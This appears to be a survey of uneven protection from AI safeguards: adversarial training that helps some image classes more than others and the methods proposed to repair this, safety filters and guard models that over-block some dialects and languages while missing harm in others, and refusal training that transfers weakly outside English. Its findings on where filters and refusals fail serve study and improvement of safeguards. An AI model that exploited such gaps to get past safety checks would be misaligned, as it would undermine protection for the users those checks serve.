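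In this example, adversarial training widens the gap in ordinary error from about 7 points to 12, while the average ordinary error hardly changes (8.5% to 8.8%). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which could by itself make a classifier more uneven, but the drop here is too small to explain the wider gap.

The theorem allows any number of features but makes many other assumptions. The two classes are equally common, and their centres are mirror images. Within a class, all features are independent and have the same spread. The boundary is a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the attack is too small to push either class's centre past the midpoint between the two. The classifier is the best possible one, as if data were unlimited. Xu and colleagues state the result for ordinary error, but robust error must move the same way, because a boundary closer to the hard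 class exposes more of it to attack.

In the example, adversarial training leaves the hard class less protected than before. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, even cats ended up better protected, because the ordinary network had no robustness to lose. The theorem is a good explanation of why the benefits are uneven, but it doesn't predict their size.

### When one class is rarer

The theorem assumes equally common classes with unequal spread. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse case, where both classes have the same spread but one is R times as common as the other. If R is 1, robustness generally lowers ordinary accuracy, and by the same amount for both classes. If R is greater than 1, the rarer class loses more accuracy.

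An attack makes the evidence from each input less reliable, so a classifier trained to resist it relies more on which class is common. In one dimension, with class centres at ±θ, a standard deviation of 1 and the rarer class on the right, the best threshold is ln R / (2θ), where R is how many times more frequent the common class is. If θ is 2 and R is 9, the threshold is 0.55. An attack of 0.5 in effect reduces θ to 1.5, which moves the best threshold to 0.73, further into the rarer class. That class's ordinary error rises from 7.3% to 10.2%, while the common class's falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.

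Hu and colleagues give a more extreme example with 4 strong features and 48 weak ones, in which one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The attacker can overturn any weak feature, so the robust classifier ignores all 48, even though together they carry most of the information. Under ordinary training, both classes have error rates below 0.1%. Robust training raises the rarer class's error rate on unattacked inputs to 50%, while the common class's stays below 0.1%.

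They chose those numbers to illustrate the point, and their analysis covers ordinary accuracy, not robust error. They also found that imbalance has a quite different effect when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common. The result is a reason to expect problems for small classes, but it doesn't hold in every case.

### Reweighting and larger margins

Xu and colleagues' fix, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), starts from a model that has already had adversarial training. The developer measures each class's ordinary error and boundary error on 300 images set aside from that class. If either error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance of 5 or 7 points, FRL gives that error more weight in the loss, trains the model further and measures again.

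Reweighting reduced ordinary errors much more than errors caused by attacks. The worst class's ordinary error fell from 33.8% to 22.5%, but the worst boundary error fell only from 55.9% to 54.2%. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error for deer, attacks on correctly classified deer succeeded less often, but the model misclassified more unaltered deer. FRL therefore also trains the weak classes on larger alterations, up to 16/255.

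Compared with PGD training, the two changes together cut the worst class's robust error from 82.7% to 69.5% and average robust error from 56.4% to 52.7%. But FRL borrows its loss from TRADES, so TRADES is the closer comparison. TRADES alone, at its stronger setting, had a worst-class robust error of 77.6% and an average of 49.3%, so FRL lowers the worst-class error by 8 points but raises the average by 3.

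### Attack strength set for each class

*CFA* (2023) does the opposite of FRL and trains the hard classes on weaker attacks. Worst-class accuracy can also swing by nearly 10 points between neighbouring saved versions of a model, so CFA averages the parameters of several versions and leaves out those that do too badly in validation. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), CFA raised TRADES's worst-class robust accuracy from 20.7% to 26.5% and its average from 49.1% to 50.1%.

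It is odd that both larger and smaller attacks on the hard classes help. This may be partly because each method also changes something else: FRL reweights, and CFA averages parameters. With larger attacks but no reweighting, FRL's worst-class robust error was 75.5%, only 2 points lower than that of TRADES. *DAFA* (2024) varies both the weight and the attack size according to how similar the classes are, and reports that each change helps on its own.

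Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), from Sun and colleagues, adapts the attack to each image. The attack stops as soon as the model's answer becomes wrong, and the model trains on the last version it got right and the first it got wrong. This avoids training the model on extreme versions of images that were already easy to attack. A second term in the loss discourages the altered images from concentrating in a few wrong classes.

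Sun and colleagues reported that, under a PGD attack, BAT had much lower robust error than PGD training, both for the worst class (70% against 81%) and on average (44% against 53%). Most of this benefit disappeared when Zhi and colleagues retested BAT with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is much harder to withstand. On CIFAR-10, BAT's robust accuracy was 3 points higher than plain PGD training's for the worst class but 2 points lower on average. On SVHN, it was far lower for both the worst class (16% against 32%) and the average (25% against 47%).

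### Training for the worst class

A more direct approach is to change the objective. In place of the average loss, Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, minimise the largest loss of any class:

min over f of max over k of R_k(f)

Here R_k is the average loss on class k under attack. Li and Liu treat this as a repeated game and use the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for shifting weight among several options as results come in. The full procedure for K classes is:

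1. Set aside a validation set. Create K + 1 weights, one for each class and one (k = 0) for all the data together, and set each to 1/(K + 1).
2. Attack the training images, as in ordinary adversarial training, and calculate the loss for each class and for all the data.
3. Multiply each loss by its weight, add them up, and adjust the model to reduce the total.
4. Attack the validation images and record each loss, L_k.
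5. Set each new weight in proportion to exp(η × the sum of L_k over all rounds so far), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of rounds, and keep the version with the lowest validation loss on the hardest class.

The constant η controls how fast the weights change. If the loss for cats exceeds the loss for cars by 0.5 in every round and η is 0.1, the weight on cats is 2.7 times the weight on cars after 20 rounds and 7.4 times after 40.

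Compared with TRADES, WAT with η at 0.1 raised the worst class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.7% to 30.1% and lowered the average from 48.6% to 46.0%. Raising η to 0.5 added one more point for the worst class and lowered the average by another 2 points. Class weights are hard to choose by hand. When Li and Liu raised the weight of the weakest class from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class accuracy improved greatly and the average barely fell, but raising the weight further to 0.25 made both worse.

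Concentrating entirely on the worst class can make training too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues' method, FAAL, therefore limits how far the class weights can move from equality. For each batch of images, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the weights within that limit that give the highest loss, then trains with them. It needs no validation set and can improve an existing model in two passes through the data. On a large PGD-trained network, it raised worst-class robust accuracy from 24.4% to 35.7% and lowered the average from 52.5% to 50.8%. Adding small harmful changes to the model's parameters during training raised worst-class accuracy to 36.9%, with no drop in the average. FRL needed 80 passes on the same network to reach 33.1%, and its average fell to 47.0%.

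Zhi and colleagues' method, CODA (class optimal distribution adversarial training), also limits the weights but measures the distance from equality differently, which gives an exact formula. Maximising over the allowed weights turns out to be the same as minimising

average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

where η now sets how far the weights may stray. Each class gets the weight

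p_k = (1/K) × [1 + √η × (R_k − average) / standard deviation]

With ten classes and η at 0.5, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 0.17, and a class one standard deviation below gets 0.03. If a class's loss is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the average (1.4 in this example), its weight is negative, so making the model worse at that class improves the training objective, which is levelling down. In practice, CODA still raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 18.8% under PGD training to 32.3%, while the average fell slightly, from 47.0% to 46.6%. TRADES had a higher average, at 49.5%, but its worst class was at 24.5%.

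### Regularising the confusion matrix

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that the class that does worst in training may not be the worst in testing. Methods that reweight classes therefore can't reliably assume that a class which does badly in training will also do badly on new images. FRL and FAAL can make the mismatch larger.

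Their alternative uses the robust confusion matrix, a table with a column for each true class and a row for each label the model might give. Each entry is the share of a class's attacked images that the model mistakes for one particular other class, and the diagonal is zero. Adding up a column gives that class's robust error, so the worst class's robust error is the largest column sum. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-class error on new data is at most

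ν × (spectral norm of the training confusion matrix) + a term for the model and the data

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Unlike a column sum, which covers only one class, it reflects the whole pattern of confusion between classes. The constant ν could be as large as the square root of the number of classes, but it never exceeded 1.16 in a million random ten-class matrices. The second term grows as the smallest class gets smaller.

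Training then adds a penalty on the spectral norm. Error counts change in whole steps, so they can't show training which direction to move in. Jin and colleagues therefore replace each count with a smooth measure of how wrong the model's answer was. Two passes of this training raised a large TRADES network's worst-class robust accuracy from 23.2% to 36.3% and its average robust accuracy from 52.5% to 53.5%. With a stronger starting model, the worst class rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, but the average fell from 56.2% to 54.5%.

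### How much the repairs gain

Two sets of tests can be roughly compared because both used CIFAR-10 and similar small networks. Zhi and colleagues ran the first set, and the second comes from Zhang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Method | First set, average | First set, worst class | Second set, average | Second set, worst class |
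| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 47.0 | 18.8 | 47.4 | 12.9 |
| TRADES | 49.5 | 24.5 | 49.1 | 20.7 |
| FRL | 46.1 | 26.4 | – | – |
| BAT | 44.9 | 21.9 | – | – |
| CFA | – | – | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| WAT | 46.8 | 30.9 | 46.2 | 30.7 |
| FAAL | – | – | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| CODA | 46.6 | 32.3 | – | – |
| Confusion matrix | – | – | 49.7 | 34.9 |

The better repairs raise accuracy on the worst class by 8 to 14 points over TRADES, while the change in average accuracy ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of about half a point. This is a good tradeoff, and the worst-class gains are probably too large to be luck. The ranking among the better methods is less certain. The same PGD training produced a worst-class accuracy of 12.9% in one set and 18.8% in the other, a larger difference than most of those between repairs. With 1,000 test images per class, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points.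 *DAFA* reports averages over 15 saved models for this reason.

Among these methods, Jin and colleagues report the highest worst-class accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 39.3% at the usual attack limit of 8/255. Their repair lowered the average only from 63.3% to 62.7%. But they started with a much larger network, trained on a million additional generated images, whose worst-class accuracy was already 35.1%, about 12 points higher than that of the TRADES network above. The bigger model and extra data had helped the worst class about as much as the repairs do.

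Results on datasets with more classes are much weaker evidence. On CIFAR-100, Jin and colleagues report a worst-class accuracy of 4%, compared with 1% for TRADES. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) points out that the dataset has only 100 test images per class, so the improvement amounts to three images. That paper, which proposes another fix, instead reports average accuracy over the worst-performing tenth of classes.

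### From classes to user groups

Xu et al. suggested, but did not test, that an adversarially trained face identification system might be less safe for some ethnic communities than for others. Zhang et al. and Jin et al. caution that "robust fairness", this literature's term for evenness across classes, may differ from fairness as the rest of machine learning defines it.

Protecting one class can expose another because they share a boundary, so moving it to protect cars exposes cats. User groups usually don't face this trade-off, because each group has members on both sides of the boundary. Take the earlier one-dimensional example, but let the two spreads belong to two user groups, A and B, instead of two classes. In each group, half of the cases are harmful, centred at +2, and half are harmless, centred at −2. The standard deviation is 1 for group A and 2 for group B. By symmetry, the best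 threshold is 0 with or without an attack, so adversarial training changes nothing. Attacks still make the classifier wrong on 22.7% of B's cases and only 6.7% of A's, but this is because B's cases vary more, not because of the theorem's mechanism.

The class result does apply to groups when they contain different mixes of classes. Suppose 80% of one group's cases and 20% of another's fall in the theorem's hard class, and the groups are otherwise alike. The gap between the groups is then 60% of the gap between the classes, so adversarial training widens it from about 3 points to 8. Similarly, a skin-disease classifier that is easy to attack on pictures of melanoma could protect older patients less, since they have melanoma more often. When the groups are the same as the classes, as with age bands in a model that predicts age, the gap between groups equals the gap between classes.

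Hu and colleagues' example suggests another possible cause. A robust classifier ignores features that an attacker can easily alter. If a small group's cases can be recognised mainly by such features, for instance an unusual spelling, that group would lose more than the rest. This is plausible but goes beyond what they proved, because their groups are classes too.

Tests on data about people have had mixed results. Nanda and colleagues found racial differences in robustness among networks trained on face photographs. On the Adult Income census records, however, adversarial training limited how much a gap between groups grew under attack. The CIFAR-10 results therefore do not show that adversarial training always makes protection less equal for people.

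WAT, FAAL and CODA would be easy to adapt to user groups, since they need only a group label in place of the class label. The idea behind them partly came from work on groups. Shah and colleagues connect this literature to GroupDRO, a 2020 method for training on the worst-served group, and Zhang and colleagues build on the same approach. Repairs that depend on confusion between classes have no counterpart for groups. A filter predicts whether a message is harmful, not whether its writer speaks Hindi or English, so there is no matrix of confusion between groups to regularise.

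The main practical obstacle is a lack of data on user groups. Every training image has a class label, but records of users' language, skin tone or region are often missing, and some groups are small. FRL adjusts its weights using 300 validation images per class, enough to measure a robust error of 80% to within about 2 points. With 30 people in a group, the margin is about 7 points, more than FRL's tolerance of 5, so the weights would largely follow noise. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, identify and augment individual hard examples, which could in principle work without group labels. This would help the worst-served group only if the method identified that group's cases as hard.

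## Filters that over-block some speakers and miss attacks on them

Researchers often have no record of who a user is, but they can usually tell the writer's language, and sometimes the dialect, from the text a filter checks. They can therefore compare filters' errors across groups of speakers, which is much harder for most other defences.

### How a filter decides

A filter turns a text into a decision in four steps:

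1. It receives the text, such as a social media post or a request to a chatbot.
2. It gives the text a score. A keyword filter scores 1 if the text contains a word on its list and 0 if not. A classifier gives a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the labelled examples it learned from.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5.
4. It blocks the text if the score reaches the threshold and lets it pass otherwise.

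Guard models work similarly. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a language model trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, some of them real conversations with chatbots and others translated from an English safety dataset. The probability the model assigns to the answer "harmful" can serve as the score. With Qwen3Guard, an operator sets the sensitivity by deciding whether the label "controversial" counts as an alarm.

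### Calibration and discrimination

A filter can serve a group badly because its scores for that group are too high or too low for the threshold, which is a calibration problem. It can also fail because its scores don't separate the group's harmful text from its harmless text, which is a problem of discrimination in the statistical sense.

The usual measure of how well a filter separates harmful text from harmless text is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

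In the invented example below, scores run from 0 to 100 and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10.

| Group | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | AUC | Threshold | Harmless blocked | Harmful missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 60 | 0.98 | 50 | 2% | 16% |
| B | 45 | 75 | 0.98 | 50 | 31% | 1% |
| B | 45 | 75 | 0.98 | 65 | 2% | 16% |
| C | 45 | 50 | 0.64 | 50 | 31% | 50% |
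| C | 45 | 50 | 0.64 | 65 | 2% | 93% |
| C | 45 | 50 | 0.64 | 40 | 69% | 16% |

At a threshold of 50, the filter blocks 31% of harmless text from both B and C, so the false-positive rate alone can't distinguish B's problem from C's. Raising the threshold to 65 gives B the same error rates as A, but for C it lets 93% of harmful text through. Matching A's miss rate for C would block 69% of C's harmless text, so only a better model would help C.

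Calibration varies between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested general decision systems, not safety filters, that act only when their confidence is high enough. On items that the models got right in both languages, the English version passed a single threshold about 9 to 12 percentage points more often than the versions in 50 other languages. In one of its datasets, keeping errors within 5% required a threshold of 0.52 in English and thresholds from 0.44 to 0.94 in the other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) recommends checking calibration in each language before deployment, because validating a threshold only in English doesn't show whether it works badly in another language.

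### Early findings on dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. It wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% in English typical of white users. Its accuracy was still higher on African American English (94% against 88%), because the crowd workers had labelled the great majority of those tweets offensive. In a separate experiment, 43% of annotators thought that a tweet in African American English could offend someone, but this share fell to 33% when annotators were told the tweet's likely dialect.

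Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets. In all five cases, the classifiers tended to flag tweets in language associated with black users more often than tweets in language associated with white users. One classifier marked 17% of the first group as offensive, against 6.5% of the second. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison doesn't directly measure wrongful flags. But the researchers had expected the white users' tweets to contain more racist language, if anything.

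### Five English dialects and an image generator

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that screen requests to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and wrote 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions, all in Standard American English. They then used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each prompt in five other dialects. This gave 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard version asking for the same picture.

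They tested three text filters: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless blocked | NSFW-T, harmful missed | LatentGuard, harmless blocked | LatentGuard, harmful missed | OpenAI, harmless blocked | OpenAI, harmful missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
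| Standard American | 15.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 47.6 | 0.1 | 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 0.2 | 71.8 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 58.1 | 0.3 | 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 0.2 | 74.6 |

NSFW-T over-blocked prompts in Chicano and African American English, while OpenAI's service missed slightly more harmful prompts in most of the dialects. That increase is small compared with the 70% of harmful prompts the service missed in Standard American English. About 800 of the "harmful" prompts concern logos, cartoon characters or politics, which a general moderation service may have no reason to flag. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in four of the dialects, which Kim and colleagues also count as a bias, although it is better protection. LatentGuard's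 more serious fault is that it blocked about twice as many harmless prompts in African American and Singaporean English.

NSFW-T's two worst results seem to have different causes. In African American English, its average score rose by about the same amount on harmless prompts (0.14) and harmful ones (0.13). This looks like poor calibration, and a higher threshold would probably correct most of it. In Chicano English, the score rose by 0.23 on harmless prompts but only 0.05 on harmful ones, so the filter became worse at telling them apart.

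Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text by adding random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals, on a similarity measure, as the dialect versions were. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point. With the effect of the errors subtracted, NSFW-T's false-positive rate was still 28.29 points higher for Chicano English, and the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught was still 1.96 points lower for African American English.

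This rules out misspelling as the explanation, but not informality. When GPT-5.4 rewrote an image prompt about a train into Chicano English, the train's lights became "all glowing and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. Translating them back into Standard American English preserved the content in 98% of cases, but that doesn't show that anyone writes this way. The results may partly measure how filters react to a language model's caricature of a dialect.

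The audit also covered two safeguards for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard adds a learned safety signal to the prompt. By a rough automatic measure, it spoiled 20% of harmless pictures when the request was in Standard American English and 40–50% when it was in another dialect. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation, spoiled 1% or fewer in every dialect. It treats the dialects evenly partly because it has little effect. One image classifier still judged 78–88% of its outputs for harmful dialect prompts to be harmful, compared with 1–9% for PromptGuard.

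### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both over-blocking and missed attacks in five systems: a keyword list called HurtLex, a toxicity classifier, the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters), and PolyGuard. The test cases came from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, two public suites that native speakers wrote or checked. Each language had hateful statements without offensive words and harmless look-alikes, with at least 418 look-alikes for the guard models and about 900 for the other systems.

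The table gives the range across nine of the languages, with separate figures for Arabic and for Hindi in Latin letters. All figures are percentages.

| System | Harmless flagged, nine languages | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Hate missed, nine languages | Hate missed, Arabic | Hate missed, Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 14–53 | 4 | 0 | 54–85 | 100 | 100 |
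| Toxicity classifier | 39–62 | 44 | 58 | 19–54 | 52 | 19 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 40–50 | 43 | 23 | 15–42 | 50 | 72 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 23–31 | 29 | 20 | 9–24 | 63 | 77 |
| PolyGuard | 59–65 | 69 | 57 | 1–6 | 16 | 40 |

If a filter flagged texts at random, its two error rates would add up to 100%. For the large Qwen3Guard they add up to 35% in English, 92% in Arabic and 97% in Hindi, so in Hindi the model flags harmful and harmless text at almost the same rate. The keyword list reaches 100% on Hindi written in Latin letters. It contains Hindi words only in Hindi's own script, so it flagged none of these texts and missed all the hate in them.

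The words the keyword list matched often name a group of people, such as "gay" or "black". These words produced many of its false alarms and many of its correct detections. The more of a language the list covered, the more harmless text it flagged and the less hate it missed.

Sabadin and colleagues then compared how well each system ranked hate above the harmless look-alikes with how well individual native speakers had labelled the same cases. The figures below are AUCs for the systems and balanced accuracy for the annotators and the keyword list. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and harmless cases judged correctly. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

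| System | Nine languages | Arabic | Hindi (Latin letters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 0.43–0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.59–0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.77–0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.77–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.70–0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Systems did reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The annotators' standard in English is probably too high, because the English test suite kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label. Excluding English, systems still did reliably worse in 46 of the 50 remaining combinations.

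The larger guard models were better on average but more unequal. Across the nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. No language's AUC fell, but Arabic gained only 0.04 and Hindi written in Latin letters gained nothing. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. Arabic and Hindi are both among PolyGuard's 17 languages, but machine translation into Hindi normally produces Hindi script, which may partly explain the Hindi result.

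These hate-speech tests use templates, and real abuse is more varied. The suites aren't exact translations of one another, so some of the difference between languages may come from the test cases. Some systems may also have been trained on the tests, because HateCheck has been public since 2021. The biggest limitation is that the guard models aren't intended to detect hate speech.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a detector company that Sabadin runs. They argue that filters should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, which is also Tuteliq's approach. They did not test that claim or any Tuteliq product. They released their code and the output for every case, so others can check the figures.

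### Guard models on their intended task

Tests on chatbot requests also show large gaps between languages, though not always in the same direction. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the start-up Astroware AI reports that the smaller of its own guard models blocked 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The model missed only 5.8% of harmful prompts in Indic languages and 8.7% in Southeast Asian languages. These figures probably describe only Hindi and Thai, because the published averages match PolyGuard's 17-language test set, which includes no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages.

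One filter therefore raises too many false alarms on Hindi, while another gives Hindi speakers too little protection. The two cases involve different models and tasks, and probably different scripts. A single label such as "over-blocked" or "under-protected" doesn't describe how all filters treat a language community.

Astroware attributes the over-blocking to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 29% of its Indic data and 30% of its Southeast Asian data, compared with 45% of its English data. This explanation is not convincing, because the share was even lower for European languages (27%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), and the model did not over-block those languages much more than English, if at all.

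Such gaps aren't inevitable. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained for 11 languages that averages an F1 of 0.88 on users' prompts, with limited variation between languages. However, this is the developers' own test, and F1 combines false positives and false negatives into one score, so it can't rule out over-blocking in one language and under-protection in another.

### Text about a group

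Developers also use filters to remove unwanted text from a language model's pretraining data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these filters and three guard models on English web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 57% of sentences mentioning women and 42% of those mentioning men. The other two guard models, Llama Guard and MD-Judge, showed the same pattern. Llama Guard also flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions.

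These rates come from sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how often a guard model flags an ordinary mention. They also don't show that the flags were wrong. A list of sexual words caught 99% of the Central American sentences, which suggests that many came from pornography or escort advertising.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. But the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were judging whether to remove a text from training data, not whether to block it in a conversation. They wanted to keep one sentence that advertised call girls in Hyderabad. The audit is good evidence that filters treat mentions of some groups differently, but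 weaker evidence about how much of the difference is error.

### Why lowering sensitivity can remove protection

Raising a filter's threshold reduces over-blocking but also lets more abuse through. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the people whose harmless messages a filter blocks are often also the people it protects. The filter may punish victims of abuse by mistaking a minority's speech for abuse, and when it misses abuse of that minority, nobody can act against the abusers.

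How much protection a group loses when the threshold is raised depends on whether the problem is calibration or discrimination. In the invented example, a higher threshold raises group B's miss rate from 1% to 16%, matching group A's current rate, but raises group C's from 50% to 93%.

Arabic speakers are in a similar position to group C. PolyGuard and the large Qwen3Guard have the same AUC in Arabic, 0.59, but PolyGuard is far more sensitive. Replacing PolyGuard with Qwen3Guard would cut the share of harmless Arabic cases flagged from 69% to 29%, but raise the share of hate missed from 16% to 63%. A platform that recorded only complaints about wrongful blocking would count this as a large improvement because it wouldn't measure the missed hate.

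A change in sensitivity can also reduce performance more in some languages than in others, as Qwen3Guard's results in English and Arabic showed. In the 30 languages that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* groups together as "others", the average F1 of a middle-sized version fell from 79.8 to 40.7 when "controversial" no longer counted as an alarm.

### Retraining the filter

Better training can reduce over-blocking without this loss. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic text while ignoring signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on that dialect and barely affected how well the classifier detected hate speech.

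Kim and colleagues instead retrained the kind of classifier used in NSFW-T on their own prompts, varying the share in non-standard dialects while keeping the training set the same size. They also grouped the prompts by dialect and by whether they were harmful, and tried drawing equally from every group in each training batch. They did this with and without GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to the worst-served group. The table shows averages over ten runs.

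| Share of training prompts in other dialects | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst group's accuracy (%) | Gap in harmless prompts blocked (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary | 95.04 | 68.17 | 11.47 |
| 0.5% | Ordinary | 97.72 | 84.58 | 5.24 |
| 0.5% | Balanced batches | 98.70 | 90.79 | 3.00 |
| 0.5% | GroupDRO | 98.73 | 91.50 | 2.93 |
| 1% | Ordinary | 99.95 | 99.54 | 0.12 |
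| Five-sixths | Ordinary | 100.00 | 99.95 | 0.00 |

The gap is the average difference in false-positive rate between each dialect and Standard American English. It almost vanished once 1% of the training prompts, only about 40, were in other dialects. The share of harmful prompts caught stayed practically the same across dialects, so the improvement did not come from lower sensitivity. Balanced batches and GroupDRO may have helped at 0.5%, but results varied too much for ten runs to show whether they did.

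The near-perfect accuracy reflects an easy task, so 40 examples can't be expected to fix a real filter. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, and the harmless ones contained a lot of camera jargon, such as lens sizes, that the classifier could have used to tell them apart. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect prompts in both the training and test sets, so the classifier only had to learn one model's version of each dialect.

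## Refusal training across languages

Refusal training, unlike a filter, changes the chatbot itself. Developers do most of this training in English and rely on it to work in other languages. In some models it works almost as well in those languages, while in others it fails much more often. Some models refuse less reliably in English than in any other language tested.

### How refusal training works

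Companies' methods differ, but a typical procedure is:

1. Collect harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them.
2. Write a refusal for each harmful request and a useful answer for each harmless one.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more likely (supervised fine-tuning).
4. Have the model produce several responses to new requests, and ask people which they prefer.
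5. Train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the chatbot further.

The harmless requests keep the model from learning to refuse too much. The procedure doesn't define harm, so the model has to learn from the examples what harmful requests have in common. If nearly all the examples are in English, it may learn to recognize harmful requests by their meaning, which would work in any language, or partly by their English wording.

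### Why refusals may not carry over

Safety examples outside English are scarce. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 207 studies and finds that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages, which have little digital text but can have many speakers (Javanese has about 83 million). It also reports that reward models pick the better response only 49–50% of the time in such languages, no better than chance. At that accuracy, Step 5 would teach the chatbot nothing useful.

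The shortage is hard to fix. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out that recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant work is slow and expensive. Machine translation is cheaper, but language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, even when a developer needs them for safety training. Translations also tend to keep the people, places and organisations of the English original. A literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports that the harm itself sometimes changes meaning in translation.

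Weak comprehension is another likely cause. A model that barely understands Twi may not recognise a harmful request in that language, but it may not be able to give useful help either.

A request may also involve a local extremist movement or an insult that never appears in English training data. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of such references by comparing translated requests with versions adapted to the local culture. Seven of the eight models gave harmful answers less often to the adapted versions. Some failures appeared only in the adapted versions, so cultural knowledge sometimes matters, but a lack of it doesn't seem to explain most of the weaker refusal outside English.

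### Refusals, garbled answers and mistranslated questions

A model that doesn't help with a harmful request may have refused it or may have failed to write a sensible answer. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction in ten African languages, using prompts that native speakers had checked. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it handled safety and on its language quality.

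| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

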